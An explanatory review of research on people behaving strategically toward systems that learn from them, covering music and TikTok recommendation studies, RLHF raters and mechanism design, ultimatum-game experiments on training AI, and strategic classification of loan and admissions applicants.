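# Honest human behaviour towards AI systems that learn from people

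## What does it mean to be honest with a system that learns from you?

Many AI systems learn how to behave from records of what people did. A music service chooses songs based on a listener's earlier plays, skips and likes. A ride-hailing company matches drivers with trips based on the rides they took or turned down, and much of a chatbot's manner comes from people who are paid to compare its answers. The builders usually treat these records as straightforward evidence of what people want. But people often know that a system is learning from them, and some behave differently because of it. Economists, voting theorists and computer scientists have studied this problem, mostly under the heading of strategic behaviour.

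A listener might skip a song she enjoys because she fears that playing it to the end would make the service play her too many like it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure" for the same reason. One participant in the paper's survey admitted to not giving a thumbs-up to songs worth liking, so that similar artists would not fill the feed.

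Suppose a listener skips a song on a music service but would turn it up on a kitchen radio, which keeps no record of what she does. The music service is a learning system, meaning an AI system whose later behaviour depends on data about what people did, said or rated. It counts the skip against the song. This relies on the exogeneity assumption, which is that how people respond to an item does not depend on the algorithm that shows it or learns from the response. The assumption fails here because the listener would respond differently to the same song on the radio.

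Behaviour is honest when a person acts or reports as they would if doing so had no effect on what the system learns or decides, as the listener does at the radio. It is strategic when they choose an action or report partly for that effect. Neither word is a moral judgment, and the listener wrongs nobody by skipping. Some acts have no point apart from their effect. Pressing a like button does not make a song sound better, so a listener who ignored the consequences would have no reason to press it. For ratings, votes and similar reports, the honest report is the one that matches the person's opinion.

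The assumption can fail well outside entertainment. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, mention Uber drivers who cancel badly paid rides they would normally accept because they have learnt that the company's algorithm does not penalise cancellations. Anyone who treated those cancellations as a fixed fact about which trips drivers will make would be wrong as soon as the company began penalising cancellations.

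### Naive and strategic policies

Cen and colleagues express the contrast in a small model, a simplified version of the one in the 2023 paper. A person and a platform interact for T rounds. In round t, the platform offers an item Zₜ, such as a song, and the person responds with a behaviour Bₜ, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing like. She then receives a utility U(Zₜ, Bₜ), a number that measures how much she got out of the round. Her policy is her rule for responding to whatever the platform offers.

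Under the naive policy she considers only the present item:

choose the B that maximises U(Zₜ, B)

Under the strategic policy she considers all the rounds, given a belief A about how the algorithm turns past behaviour into the next item:

choose the policy that maximises the expected value of U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Only the strategic policy depends on A and T. With a single round, there is nothing later to influence, so the two policies are the same. A platform that makes the exogeneity assumption treats everyone as following the naive policy.

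Whether the listener gains by skipping a song she likes depends on how many songs are still to come. Suppose the song is worth 3 to her if she plays it and 0 if she skips it. She believes that if she plays it in full, every later song will be similar and worth 1 to her, and that if she skips it, the later songs will be more varied and worth 2 each. With ten songs to come, playing gives her 3 + 10 = 13 and skipping gives her 0 + 20 = 20, so she should skip it. With only two to come, playing gives her 5 and skipping gives her 4, so she should play it, although she likes the song no more than she did with ten to come.

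A user's belief about the algorithm matters as much as the number of rounds, even if that belief is wrong. Cen and colleagues use the example of a cat video that a person would enjoy but does not want repeated for weeks. Someone who thinks the platform measures viewing time stops the video early. Someone with the same tastes who thinks only likes and comments count watches to the end without liking or commenting. An analyst comparing their records would wrongly conclude that their tastes differ, when they only disagree about how the platform works. In an experiment with a music player, which the next section describes, Cen and colleagues varied only what participants believed, and their behaviour changed.

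### Lies, lessons, carelessness, sabotage and mistakes

Strategic behaviour overlaps with several more familiar things, including lying. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, so the listener's skip, which states nothing, is not a lie. A man who understates his drinking to a health chatbot out of embarrassment is lying, but he is not acting strategically, because he gives no thought to what the system will do with his answer.

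Teaching is strategic and entirely friendly. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when one person trains one robot whose only objective is to serve her, she has an incentive to teach it her preferences as well as she can. She might fold a shirt slowly, with large movements she would never bother with alone. People can even teach through false reports. In the music experiment, one participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in the hope of hearing more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm."

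A careless rater who is paid per comparison might click the left-hand answer every time to finish sooner, without trying to influence what the system learns. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, treats a rater's effort and her truthfulness as separate parts of her behaviour. Sincere and attentive raters make mistakes too. One may prefer an answer with the wrong date because it reads well and she does not know the right one. The *Cognitive Science* agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of such error.

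Sabotage is entirely strategic, since the saboteur acts only to cause damage. A disgruntled contractor might mark dangerous answers as helpful so that the finished model disgraces the company. It is not always easy to tell who is a saboteur. Another participant in the survey of Cen and colleagues clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike and "dislike" on ones they like, so that the algorithm can never predict exactly what they want. This person wants a more varied feed and is probably not a saboteur, but their ratings are about as misleading as a saboteur's would be.

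Strategic acts can also leave the platform better off. In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues imagine a service that sorts films into horror and comedy and classes each viewer as someone who clicks on horror, on comedy or on anything. A viewer likes most of the horror films and a few of the comedies, say eight in ten and one in ten (these proportions are invented). If she honestly clicks on everything she likes, the service's estimate settles on "anything", half of her feed is comedy, and she clicks on 45 percent of recommendations. If she strategically skips every comedy, even those she would enjoy, the estimate settles on "horror", 99 percent of her feed is horror, and she clicks on 79 percent. She gains, and so does the service, which in this model earns from every click. More generally, when the interests of person and platform coincide exactly, strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's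 payoff as long as the algorithm doesn't change.

A forecast based on the viewer's record can be wrong when the algorithm changes. Her record contains no clicks on comedies, so it doesn't show that she likes some. If the company considers demoting films it classes as toxic, including many of her horror films, the forecast will show her clicks collapsing, although in reality she would adapt and start clicking on comedies. Cen and colleagues prove that in some cases the forecast shows a loss when the change would bring a gain. A similar result holds even if the service's model of the viewer is detailed enough to represent almost any pattern of clicking, because the pattern itself depends on the algorithm in use. The proofs do not establish how often this happens.

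### Learning from raters

The best-known way chatbots learn from people is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a four-step process that grew out of work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

1. The developer collects pairs of answers that a language model gave to the same prompt.
2. A rater, a person whose judgements of model outputs go into the training, picks the better answer in each pair.
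3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
4. The developer trains the language model further, so that its answers score well with the reward model.

The third step commonly relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, describe its use on randomly drawn pairs as the popular approach, though a wasteful one when money for raters is short. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

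P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the chance that the rater prefers A is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73 percent. Equal rewards give 50 percent. In training, the developer works backwards from the raters' choices to the rewards. If 73 raters out of 100 choose A, the fitted rewards differ by about 1.

The formula treats the 27 who chose B as noise. It has no term for a rater who thinks A is better but picks B to move the model. If ten of the 73 did this, the split would be 63 to 37, and the fitted gap would fall from about 1 to 0.53. Omitting such a term is the exogeneity assumption again, here that a choice between two answers depends only on those answers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) stresses that a reward model is in any case an imperfect proxy for what people want. Step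 four pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, even where the score is wrong.

### Rules under which honesty is the best choice

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that developers elicit feedback through a mechanism rather than passively observing it. A mechanism, such as an election or auction, is a rule, known in advance, that turns people's reports or actions into an outcome and sometimes payments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic agents once they understand how their answers combine. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how a mechanism works with a host who wants two greedy people to share a cake equally. Without a rule, whoever holds the knife takes the whole cake. If the cutter has to choose second, greed leads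 them to cut evenly.

A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest reporting is in each person's interest, given stated assumptions about the others. Suppose a company pays two raters whenever their answers match. If the first rater answers honestly, and the second expects him to judge much as she does, she earns the most by answering honestly too. But if he always clicks the left-hand answer, she earns the most by clicking it too, whatever she thinks of it.

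Strategyproofness removes that dependence. A mechanism is strategyproof if honest reporting is best for each person whatever the others report. *The Alignment Game* (2025) takes the term from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. The standard example, which Zhang and colleagues also use, is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at 100 can do no better than bid 100. A lower bid does not reduce the price if she wins, and it may lose her a painting she could have had for 80. A higher bid changes the result only if it beats a rival's bid of more than 100, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. In an approximately strategyproof mechanism, a person may gain by misreporting, but never by more than a small stated amount.

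Theorists concentrate on honest mechanisms partly because of a classical result called the revelation principle. If people reach some outcome in equilibrium by gaming a set of rules, a designer can write new rules that apply their strategies for them, so that honest reports lead to the same outcome. The designer must be able to announce the new rules and keep to them.

### How the question reached AI alignment

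In 2020, Fickinger and colleagues gave an early statement of the problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. They started with the assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to maximise a human's utility, which the human knows and the machine must infer. In their version with several humans, the machine maximises some combination of everyone's utilities while each person still cares about her own, which creates what they call a "perverse incentive" to misrepresent one's preferences.

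In the June 2025 revision of their paper, *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang and colleagues call on alignment researchers to treat incentive compatibility as a problem in its own right. They complain that the field works on datasets and training algorithms but neglects the society in which a system will operate, and they recommend three tools from economics. Mechanism design means writing rules under which self-interested parties produce the outcome society wants. A computer could search for such rules, with a penalty for whatever a party might gain by misreporting. Contract theory covers how to reward a party whose motives are hidden. In Bayesian persuasion, one side chooses what information to reveal so that the other, pursuing its own goals, does what the first side hoped.

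The proposal is a set of sketches, and the self-interested parties in its formulas are mostly AI agents. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda likewise focuses on incentives for strategic AI agents, while human judges appear in the institute's cognitive science agenda as people who make errors. A rater who judges perfectly well but answers with an eye to the result fits neither description. There is work on such people, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists "strategyproof alignment" as a separate line of research. The underlying question is whether anyone can design a learning system that makes honesty the best strategy, so that the listener still does best to play the song even when she knows exactly what the service will do with her skip.

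## Do people change their behaviour when a system learns from them?

A platform cannot easily tell from its own records whether people are behaving strategically. A like is recorded the same way whether the listener loved the song or wanted to steer her feed. Her actions also affect which songs she hears next, so her tastes and tactics soon get mixed up in the data. Cen and colleagues therefore built a music player that chose songs at random, whatever participants did. The researchers varied only what participants believed about the algorithm. They knew of no earlier experiment on the question, as previous work had mostly asked people to describe their own behaviour.

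### The music-player experiment

The team recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657, excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song.

Before the music started, half of the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend new artists to them at the end. The other half read that the study would find out what music people in general like. The promise of recommendations gives a strategic listener a reason to change their behaviour, whereas a naive listener should behave the same with or without it.

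Between the two sessions, the researchers also varied what people knew about the algorithm. One group read that it would now rely more on likes and dislikes, a second read that it would rely more on how long they listened to each song, and a third received no new information.

People who thought that likes and dislikes counted most rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who thought that listening time counted most. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give 1.8. The group that learned nothing new was about halfway between. Cen and colleagues infer that this group already assumed, from using services like Spotify, that likes matter. People who heard that listening time mattered more used the buttons less.

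The promise of recommendations also led participants to rate 3.6 more songs than the others did, make three more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and click the player's other controls about seven more times. They spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. Someone who only wanted to enjoy ten minutes of music would have no reason to hurry like this, so these participants seem to have sacrificed some listening to give the algorithm more information.

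A less interesting explanation is what psychologists call experimenter demand, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to see and oblige them. Someone who reads that likes are important might press like out of politeness. For the promise of recommendations, the design of Cen and colleagues' study answers this objection well. Each participant read only one version of the study's purpose, so they could not compare the two, and neither version hinted at which actions the algorithm counted. People still clicked more on controls that no instruction had mentioned. Politeness also doesn't explain why the listening-time group pressed like less often, since their instructions did not discuss likes.

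Two further arguments in the paper are weaker. The first is that younger people responded to the promise mainly with quick skips and older people with ratings and other clicks, a difference that a shared wish to please would not obviously produce. But people of different ages might have different ideas about how to be a helpful participant. The second is that people in the likes group varied their listening time less from song to song. The researchers call this change significant in their discussion section, but they report in their results section that it was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

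Information about the algorithm had about the same effect on participants who had been promised recommendations as on those who had not. If people respond to this information because they want better recommendations, it should matter most to those who have been promised some. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants were following habits from real platforms, where they believe that likes are the best way to get their message across. That is plausible, but politeness remains a more likely explanation for the results about likes than for the results about the promise. The promise led people who used music services more than once a week to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users. This supports Cen and colleagues' case, because frequent users had more to gain from good recommendations.

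The experiment probably understates how far people depart from their ordinary listening behaviour at home, because even the participants without a promise knew that someone was using their behaviour to learn about musical taste. Pressing like more often is not necessarily dishonest, and the 11.7 ratings may all have been sincere. The data also cannot show how many individuals changed their behaviour, because the comparison is between group averages.

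Even sincere ratings can mislead a company. If it tries out a new algorithm and likes go up, it could wrongly conclude that users prefer the new recommendations. Cen and colleagues point out that users might like them less, and be pressing the button more often to steer the algorithm towards something else. In their experiment, a sentence or two of instructions nearly doubled the number of ratings while the songs stayed the same.

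### What people say they do on real platforms

After the music, Cen and colleagues asked the participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in daily life. About 47 percent described doing so, 28 percent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten sessions, and the share of strategic answers had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to get more like it, which may have prompted people to remember doing the same.

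Several respondents said they use private browsing to look at things they don't want reflected in their recommendations. One keeps many YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't affect the main one, and another gets nervous when a friend with different musical tastes borrows their phone. Someone else searches for a product on Google when they want to see advertisements for it. Most of this behaviour would never appear in a music service's records, which would just have certain parts missing.

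For *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, how they use TikTok. Nearly 60 percent said they actively consider what TikTok will show them later when they choose what to watch or like. One respondent deliberately watches videos in the "correct" categories to the end, even dull ones, and skips videos in the wrong categories. Another clicks "like" on animal videos and comedy for a while whenever the feed gets too dark. A third respondent is very interested in religion but keeps that interest off TikTok, which they consider too frivolous for it. Haupt and colleagues used these answers to design a mathematical model in which users signal their tastes to a platform.

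We can't conclude much from the gap between 47 and 60 percent, because the two surveys used different questions about different services. Participants in both did paid tasks online and probably think about algorithms more than most people do. Unlike the music experiment, the surveys provide evidence that people do these things without a researcher suggesting how the algorithm works.

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 34 users of Chinese platforms, mainly Xiaohongshu, a site for sharing posts and pictures, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and most participants were between 18 and 25. Engineers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing a "not interested" button, from implicit feedback, such as clicking on a post, which they treat as a by-product of ordinary use. Li and colleagues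 found that people often give implicit feedback on purpose.

Of the 34 participants, 21 had pressed "not interested", and 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to signal the same thing. Nineteen had searched for something in order to change their recommendations, and 12 had stopped using an app or switched to another when the feed no longer suited them, in one case to let the system "cool down". One participant had tried talking aloud about a subject so that the platform would pick it up. People also search because they need information and swipe because they are bored, and the platform's log doesn't distinguish these searches and swipes from the ones meant to change the feed.

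One woman swiped instead of pressing the "not interested" button on a post because she thought that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. She withheld her true opinion for the sake of strangers rather than to change her own feed. This is strategic behaviour, though it is hard to object to.

These efforts often fail. Another participant had searched repeatedly for a volleyball anime called *Haikyuu!!* and was shown a lot of related merchandise. When she lost interest, she searched for a new series, but the platform kept showing her *Haikyuu!!* A third searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. People act on theories about the algorithm pieced together from experience, and these theories are sometimes wrong.

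### Paying to make an AI fair

The listener who steers her feed expects to enjoy the result. Three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis wanted to know whether people would also change their behaviour when it cost them money and somebody else would benefit. They used the ultimatum game, which economists have studied since the early 1980s. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, the money is divided that way, and if the responder refuses, neither player gets anything.

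Responders tend to refuse offers below about 30 percent of the total, even though accepting any offer above zero would earn them more money. They would rather get nothing than let a greedy proposer profit, so researchers can use the game to measure how much money people will give up for fairness.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, 213 people played 24 rounds as responders, with offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another participant. About half of the responders learned at the start that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this during the game. The others heard nothing about training.

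People who were training an AI refused more of the unfair offers (those of $3 or less) than people who were not. Both groups accepted offers of $4 or more about equally often. There is a selfish reason to behave this way, since an AI trained on refusals of $2 may learn to offer $5. The bonus rate was also three times as high in the later session, so a round that counted for payment would bring the participant 75 cents from a $5 offer, instead of 30 cents from a $2 offer.

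In the second experiment, with over 330 people, one group again trained an AI that they would meet themselves. Another group trained an AI that only other participants would meet, and a third did no training. Both training groups refused more unfair offers than the third group, with no detectable difference between the two. The training groups also refused more offers of $4, which had not happened in the first experiment. People were apparently willing to lose money to improve how an AI would treat strangers.

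Participants were not asked to give up much money. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid each participant 5 percent of their earnings from it. Refusing $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger sums might change the result, since earlier studies found that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. They also consider whether people who trained an AI for others expected others to return the favour.

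The picture of a webcam might also have affected the results, because only the people who were training an AI saw it. It might have made them feel watched, and people who feel watched may stand up for fairness more readily, whether or not they care about the AI. A control group that saw the same picture with no mention of training would help to separate the two explanations.

### A habit that outlasts the training

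The same researchers extended this work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). People again refused money in order to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they stood to benefit. The new finding was that participants who had trained an AI in the first session still played as if they were training one when they were invited back, even though they were told that their choices would not train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that this behaviour had become a habit.

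This is a problem for anyone who hopes to collect honest data by promising not to learn from it. The returning players had no AI to influence, so they were behaving honestly, but they refused offers that many of them would probably have accepted if they had never trained an AI. The training had changed the behaviour that an engineer would want to use as the baseline. A music service that offered an unrecorded mode might find the same thing, if years of managing their feeds have taught its users to skip songs without thinking.

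The persistence also raises the question of how much thought participants gave to their refusals. The team did not ask them about their motives, according to WashU's account of the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, suggests there that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to turn down unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said.

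In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) report three experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to proposals rather than make them. In some cases, the AI would respond to the participants' own proposals in a later session. A calculating participant in that position would want the AI to accept $1 out of $10, leaving $9 for themselves. They would therefore accept every low offer during training, which would also earn them a little money immediately. Participants still refused unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

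The result counts against the idea that participants were working out how to earn the most, but it does not show that they were acting without thought. Someone who decided, after careful reflection, that an AI should reject greedy offers, including her own, would also refuse the low offers. The experiments compare intuition only with deliberation about how to earn money.

Why people change their behaviour matters a good deal to anyone trying to fix the problem. A rule that makes honesty the most profitable choice can influence people who are thinking about profit. It may have very little effect on people who refuse $2 because it feels insulting, and who feel this more keenly when they are told that an AI is learning from them. The reason hardly matters to a company that treats its training data as a neutral record, because the exogeneity assumption fails in both cases.

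### Teaching an ideal

These participants' choices are a poor guide to how they normally play, but it would be odd to call this cheating. They gave up money, some of them to benefit people they would never meet, and they were trying to teach a decent lesson.

Suppose people normally accept $3 out of $10 in 80 percent of cases and always accept $5 (these figures are invented). An AI that learns to maximise its own earnings will offer $3. It keeps $7 whenever someone accepts, so it earns 0.8 × $7 = $5.60 on average, compared with $5 from an even split. Now suppose people who know about the training accept $3 only 60 percent of the time. Offering $3 then earns an average of 0.6 × $7 = $4.20, so the AI learns to offer $5 instead.

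The participants got the fair AI they wanted. But anyone who used the same records to predict how people bargain would underestimate the acceptance rate for $3 offers by 20 percentage points. How good the data are depends on whether the builder wants to predict human behaviour or decide how a machine should behave. For the second purpose, people's ideals may be a better guide than their habits. Similarly, a rater comparing two chatbot answers might choose the one she thinks people ought to receive over the flattering one she would enjoy more, and many developers would welcome that choice.

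But the records do not show which kind of answer each person gave. People's ideas of fairness also differ more than an even split of $10 suggests. Treiman and colleagues mention the allocation of donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much waiting time, age and urgency should count. If each person who trains a system that allocates kidneys pushes it towards their own idea of fairness, the result will depend on who happens to take part and how hard they push. The 2023 experiments avoided this difficulty because nearly everyone agrees on what a fair offer is in the ultimatum game.

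The three papers also come from a single research group and use a single game. The participants never rated a chatbot's answers or learned how the AI would use their choices. A person who knew the AI would maximise its own earnings might refuse more offers than someone who thought it would copy the responder's sense of fairness.

### When the machine is only a partner

People behave differently towards machines than towards other people even when the machines don't learn from them. In a coin-tossing experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), which Treiman and colleagues cite, people were more likely to cheat when they reported their results to a machine than to a person. Other researchers found that people feel less guilty about making an unfair offer to an AI than to another human. People could behave this way without thinking about training, perhaps because it is easier to lie to something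 that can't be disappointed in them.

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment on what happens when ChatGPT makes decisions on someone's behalf. The 2,905 participants played five two-player games, including the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In every pair, ChatGPT could stand in for one participant. Its wins and losses still went to a real person, so treating ChatGPT badly hurt that person.

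People still made lower offers to the AI in the ultimatum game, and they trusted it and cooperated with it less. Dvorak and colleagues calculated from the participants' choices that the average expected payoff was 6 percent lower with the AI than with a human. The loss ranged from 3 percent in the prisoner's dilemma to 10 percent in the ultimatum game. Letting people adjust ChatGPT to their own personality by answering seven questions beforehand did not reduce the loss.

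Some of the difference came from uncertainty rather than a lack of generosity. One of the games rewarded two players for choosing the same word from a list, so the best plan was to pick the obvious one. When the partner was human, 64 percent of people chose the most popular word, "earth", compared with only 57 percent when the partner was ChatGPT. Nobody gains by being ungenerous in such a game, so the participants were apparently less sure what ChatGPT would do.

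When participants did not know whether they were facing a person or ChatGPT, they behaved about as well as they did towards someone they knew was human. They did so even though they expected other people to hand decisions over to the AI, and people in this condition did hand over about 42 percent of them. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that openness about AI, which policymakers often recommend, has a drawback. This is also awkward for research on learning systems, because hiding the AI might be the easiest way to see how people normally behave.

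The effect is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated the two alike. A correction based on American data could therefore make a company's Japanese data worse if applied there.

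People were more willing to accept 10 cents out of a dollar from an AI than from a human, according to The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, a press report. Most earlier ultimatum-game studies found the same. People seem to take less offence at a low offer when it comes from a machine. In the training studies, however, people became harder to satisfy when they knew that a machine was learning from their answers. Both effects would influence someone haggling with a shopping bot that also trains on the conversation, and the seller could not tell from the transcript how much each had contributed.

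The 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of training an AI from the effect of dealing with one. Every participant received offers from both supposed humans and supposed AIs, but only some were told that their responses would train an AI. Being told this changed how people responded, while the identity of the proposer made no clear difference. The researchers suspect this is because participants saw each proposer only as an anonymous silhouette, whereas in some earlier studies an actor sat across the table.

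## What happens when a system judges people who know how it judges?

Someone applying for a loan, a college place or a job usually cares more about what a system decides than about what it learns from her. If a bank's software gives applicants a higher score for having more credit lines, she can open another one before she applies. She then looks like a safer borrower, although she is no more likely to repay.

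Most research on this problem builds on a model from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). *Strategic Classification* begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who know the school counts books can buy ones nobody reads. The number of books then predicts very little. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

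In the model, the designer first publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people based on their features, such as income or test scores. An applicant with features x sees the rule and can change her features to x′ at a cost. She chooses the x′ that maximises

value to her of the decision f(x′) − cost of changing x to x′

The designer wants decisions that are right for people's original features. The designer has to commit to a rule before anyone responds, so it helps to work out the response in advance. Economists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game.

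### Raising the bar

Suppose a college wants every applicant whose true score is 50 or more. A place is worth 10 to each applicant, and each faked point costs 1. If the college accepts scores of 50 and above, someone with a true score of 43 will fake seven points, because she pays 7 for something worth 10. Everyone from 40 up gets in. (An applicant at exactly 40 gains nothing by faking, and this example assumes that she does it anyway. Hardt and colleagues assume that she wouldn't.)

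The college can fix this by requiring a score of 60. Applicants with true scores of 50 or more will fake any points they need, and the rest would have to spend more than a place is worth. The college now admits exactly the people it wanted, but only because qualified applicants with true scores below 60 fake the difference. It rejects an applicant with a true score of 55 who refuses to fake.

The table compares three thresholds for a group with one applicant at each whole-number score from 0 to 99, where every applicant fakes if faking is worth it to them.

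| Threshold | True scores that get in | Unqualified applicants admitted | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 and above | 10 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 and above | 5 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 50 and above | 0 | 1.1 |

To choose 60, the college needs to know how much faking costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong.

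### Who pays for accuracy?

The last column of the table shows what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the social burden, which is the least a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people. They prove that any rule more accurate than the naive one (here, the threshold of 50) imposes a higher social burden. The proof assumes that looking better always costs more and looking worse costs nothing. Under those assumptions, every rule works like a threshold on how likely a person is to be qualified. The designer can only improve on the naive rule's accuracy by raising the threshold, and a higher threshold costs more to reach.

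If anything, this measure understates the harm the college does to honest applicants. It assigns the honest applicant at 55 a cost of 5, which is what she would have to spend to gain the points she needs. In fact she spends nothing and loses a place worth 10.

Milli and colleagues recommend a rule between strict and lax, like the threshold of 55 in the table, with the exact choice depending on who stands to lose. Their example is an aid organisation after a natural disaster. A strict rule would hurt the people who most need help, because they may find it very hard to change how they look to an algorithm, while a lax rule would let false claims use up the supplies.

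The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same true scores, but each faked point costs them 2, perhaps because they can't afford a tutor who knows the tricks. With a threshold of 55, their average burden is 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the first group. With a threshold of 60, it is 2.2, compared with 1.1. Raising the threshold to 60 makes the college's decisions about the first group perfect, but qualified applicants in the second group with true scores from 50 to 54 give up, because faking would cost them more than the place is worth.

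One group can bear a heavier burden than another even if faking is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the threshold for a loan therefore increased the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise a score by one point, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

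### Gaming and improvement

So far, every point an applicant adds to her score has been fake. But she could also raise her score by studying, which the college would welcome. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it.

They imagine a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. She can cheat on the test, copy her homework from the internet, or study, which helps with both. Say an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. She has ten hours. If only the test counts, cheating earns her 30 points and studying earns her 20, so she cheats. If the teacher counts both equally, studying earns her 40 points and any mixture of cheating and copying earns 30, so she studies,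 even though it is not the fastest way to raise either mark.

If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, no sensible grading scheme would get the student to study. She could get the same points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over to earn more. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If the student can't swap studying for something that raises her marks faster, some weighted sum of the marks will get her to study. More complicated schemes can't achieve anything that a weighted sum can't, as long as higher marks never lower the grade.

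The result assumes that the teacher knows how effort turns into marks and that there is only one student, who responds perfectly. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reviews later research that relaxes some of these assumptions. When students differ in how their effort turns into marks, more complicated schemes can do better than weighted sums. When assessment is repeated, and real improvement lasts while the benefits of gaming disappear, the teacher can encourage a wider range of good behaviour.

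A review site could use the same approach to rank restaurants. Owners can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves the reviews and also brings in more visitors. A ranking that balances the two makes improving the food a better investment.

A rule can also encourage changes that are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare system whose risk estimates depend partly on a family's use of public services. Parents may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of being labelled high-risk, which leaves the family worse off and makes the estimate less accurate.

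### When both sides want the right answer

An applicant wants the bank to approve her loan, whether or not she is a good risk. A shopper looking for a coat wants the shop to recommend coats she will like, so she has no such interest in fooling it. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) extends the model to cases like the shopper's. In these cases, people change what they show the system to make its predictions more accurate, and the designer's task is to make the best use of their help.

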